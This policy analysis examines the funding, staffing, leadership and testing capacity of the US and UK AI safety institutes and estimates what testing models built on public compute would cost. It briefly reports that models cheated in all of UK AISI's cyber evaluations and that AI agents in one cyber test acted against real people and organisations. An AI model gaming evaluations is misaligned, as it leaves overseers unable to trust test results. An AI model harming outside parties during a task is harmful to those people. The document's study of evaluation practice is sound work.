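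CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, almost six to one, because it counts half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is receiving over two years. It also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably has about 30.

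UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its director (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). That is about 15 a year, and its staff also write testing software and run large studies of how AI persuades people. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The two totals are hard to compare because one model can go through several evaluations.

South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all after release, so it has not yet had to meet a launch deadline. The EU AI Office can appoint outside experts, so its capacity doesn't depend only on its own staff. Japan and Canada also have institutes, but South Korea's science ministry said in August that neither government had published a safety evaluation like South Korea's. A testing condition in Japan or Canada might have to rely on private testers at first.

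A larger budget would help only if the institutes could hire. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI had the same difficulty and needed money to attract experts for "tours of duty". The bill before the House would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

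### Who runs the American centre

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who already led the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

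In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Some of its work has since reached the public through partners. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In October, a private company published a chemistry test it had built with the centre.

Later in the year the White House moved to bring the centre under closer control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan, first reported by The Information, for three senior officials at the centre to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting arrangement that the Associated Press described in November fits that plan.

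All this slows testing, since an acting director with another job is poorly placed to recruit experts or settle an argument with a developer. It also reduces trust. A developer has to give testers an unreleased model, often with the safeguards off, and will be more open if it believes the results won't reach officials it is in dispute with. Anthropic had little reason to believe that in 2026. Without published reports, outsiders also can't check whether a political office has softened a finding.

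Trust matters more when testing is a condition of public compute than when it is voluntary, because a company partway through a compute award can't stop working with the testers without losing the award.

Some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, telling the Associated Press that officials closer to the president might gain prominence and perhaps funding. Kratsios has said publicly that the centre would benefit from more resources, and he would be one of the two people its senior staff reported to. But Congress sets the budget, and House rules currently keep the bill from authorising more than $20 million. Even with more money, the centre would need a way to show that its findings were its own. It could do that by publishing them, which costs very little.

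UK AISI is also close to its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when The New York Times visited in May, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Until December 2025 it had mostly kept its results within that group, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes many test results under its own name, so outsiders have something to check.

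### What one evaluation uses up

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed published evaluations to see what access outside testers get. Testers often had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. No leading developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 working days.

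Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less can try standard prompts and public question sets and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Such a short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. A longer one takes more of the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in 20 working days that the tested version is no longer the one on sale.

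Most of the cost of testing is expert time. UK AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring of 2026, but finding one weakness is only part of a test. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to read the records of a run to see how the model got its score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, similarly told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an AI agent's flight booking is correct may miss a serious mistake along the way.

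Testers also need more access than the public product gives them. Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access includes versions of the model without safety training, its written reasoning, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. They consider that enough for a minor update. For a model that is much more capable than the last, they recommend letting testers retrain it on their own data.

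Each kind of access can leak something valuable, so secure facilities are part of the cost. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model and access that continues after a test should have ended. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators, but a government laboratory has to guard against the same risks.

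The computing cost of testing has risen as models have become better at using long runs. AISI and Irregular found that recent models can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks. A cyber test that once needed $5,000 of computing could therefore need $50,000 to $250,000. AISI later found in similar experiments that tests with a fixed budget can also miss substantial ability in mathematics, software and health care.

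Testers can save some of this money by stopping once the result is clear, and the institute has released a tool for doing so, but they still need many runs. In one exercise AISI used 122 runs to compare seven models on two simulated networks. If each run cost $429, the price of a successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network, the exercise would have cost about $52,000 in computing.

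### How long the queue would be

Suppose a public compute programme produces 60 models a year, and one team spends 20 working days testing each. That is 1,200 team-days a year. If a team works 220 days a year, the programme would need about 5.5 full-time teams.

It would need more teams in practice, because developers fix faults and release updates. Suppose testers have to repeat the full test on 6 of the 60 models, and each model has two significant updates a year that take five days each to check. The work would then rise to 1,920 team-days, or 8.7 teams.

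A short screening test would halve this. In the second column below, every model and every update gets three days of mostly automated tests, and only a quarter of the models go on to the full 20 days.

| Work in a year | Full test for every model | Short screen first |
|---|---|---|
| First test of 60 models | 1,200 team-days | 180 team-days |
| Full test of the 15 models that the screen flags | Already included | 300 team-days |
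| Second full test of 6 models after repairs | 120 team-days | 120 team-days |
| Checks on 120 updates | 600 team-days | 360 team-days |
| Total | 1,920 team-days | 960 team-days |
| Teams needed | 8.7 | 4.4 |

If each team has eight people, the first plan needs 70 testers and the second needs 35. Thirty-five is about a third of UK AISI's staff and more than CAISI seems to have. At UK AISI's top ordinary salary, 35 people would cost about £5.1 million ($6.8 million) a year. That is less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget but two-thirds of CAISI's regular funding.

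These numbers are correct only if the screen flags all six models that need repairs. A real screen would miss some. A funder could estimate how many by sending a few randomly chosen cleared models for the full test. Testing five a year would add 100 team-days, less than half of one team's yearly work.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the kind of test that could serve as a screen. Scale AI, a private testing company, and the American centre wrote 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale ran them on about 30 leading models. The models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. If Larkfield's chemistry model scored well above 67%, testers would have good reason to examine it more closely. The questions would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

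A size threshold would shorten the queue further. If only awards of 500,000 GPU-hours or more required a full test, Britain's 2026 open call would have produced at most 16 tests. Those would take 320 team-days, or about a year's work for 1.5 teams. Small projects in hazardous fields would still need a screen.

Demand for tests would also be spread unevenly over the year, because projects in one funding round start together and tend to finish together. If 15 models needed a full test in the same month, four teams could finish only four tests within a 30-day review window. Under the sample term for Larkfield, the other 11 developers could then release their models without a finished test. Staggering the start dates of awards would spread out the work, but some researchers would have to wait for their compute.

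### Private evaluators and who pays them

Private evaluators could do some of the testing that government institutes lack the capacity for. METR and Apollo Research already test models for leading developers, and Irregular specialises in cyber-attack testing. But the developer currently decides how much these evaluators see and can stop using them, as the Associated Press pointed out.

A government could change that by accrediting evaluators and choosing which one tests each model. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license independent organisations to audit developers, according to Transformer. It would require developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

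Accreditation takes staff too, since officials have to check the evaluators' skill, security and business ties. A testing company may also sell services to the developers it is judging. And private firms can't easily do tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons. It would probably be best for accredited firms to run the screening tests, the tests of model updates and most cyber tests, and for government specialists to test the models that worry them.

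The compute programme could itself pay for the tests. Eight people working for 20 days at the British top salary would cost about £105,000 ($141,000). Larkfield's million GPU-hours are worth about $2.35 million at the rental price used earlier, so the test would cost 6% of the award's value. Employer costs, secure premises and computing could double that. For the smallest award in the open call, worth $117,500, the full test would cost more than the compute, while a three-day screen would cost about $21,000.

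UKRI gives its users machine time but no cash, so a university group couldn't pay a testing fee from the award. The funder would need to set aside money for testing when it plans the round and pay the evaluator directly. Paying directly also protects the evaluator's independence, because a firm paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy.

### Sharing the work between countries

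Institutes already share methods. UK AISI gives away its testing software and has announced partnerships with Germany and Australia. An international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices. Shared tools save a new institute from writing its own, and common methods make it easier for one government to rely on another's results.

Governments can test a model together most easily when its weights are public. Kimi K3's developer had published the weights, so the British and American governments could assess it jointly without needing permission from the company or each other. For unreleased models, cooperation depends on who gets first access, which the White House disrupted in September. By October UK AISI was again assessing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government, according to The Indian Express' *UK given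 access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Sharing tests between countries would help less with the queue that a compute programme creates than with frontier models. Several countries want to test the same frontier models, so dividing that work avoids duplication. Hardly anyone outside Britain would have planned to test Larkfield's chemistry model or a Bristol doctoral student's protein model. Another institute would be doing Britain a favour by taking some of these tests, and would probably want help with its own queue in return.

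### Testing on the public supercomputer

The funder could reserve part of the public machine for testers. One per cent of Isambard-AI's time is about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, or nearly 8,000 hours for each of 60 models, worth about $19,000 per model at the same rental price. That would cover a lot of testing for models as small as most of those built on public compute, although a large model on a long cyber task could use it up quickly.

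Public machines could also offer testers better access than they get from commercial developers. Charnock and colleagues say that the most accurate tests let evaluators inspect and alter a model's internal workings. Researchers have done this with open models, but outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a leading company's closed model. Companies fear leaks, but a model trained on a public machine need not leave it for testing. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test by reducing the number of runs needed for a reliable answer, but testers need time to learn how to use it.

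Some US lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, possibly the Department of Energy. That department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. Moving the centre there would put the testers and the supercomputers under one department. But the department is also leasing land to data-centre developers and wants their projects to succeed, so the testers would need protection from pressure within it.

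Some tests would be unsafe to run on a university supercomputer, because many other people use it and testers sometimes give hacking tools and an internet connection to a model without safeguards. UK AISI had to strengthen the security of its own testing environment in 2026, after AI agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations. Cyber tests of that kind belong in a separate, isolated facility. Larkfield's model could answer its chemistry questions on a part of Isambard-AI closed to other users.
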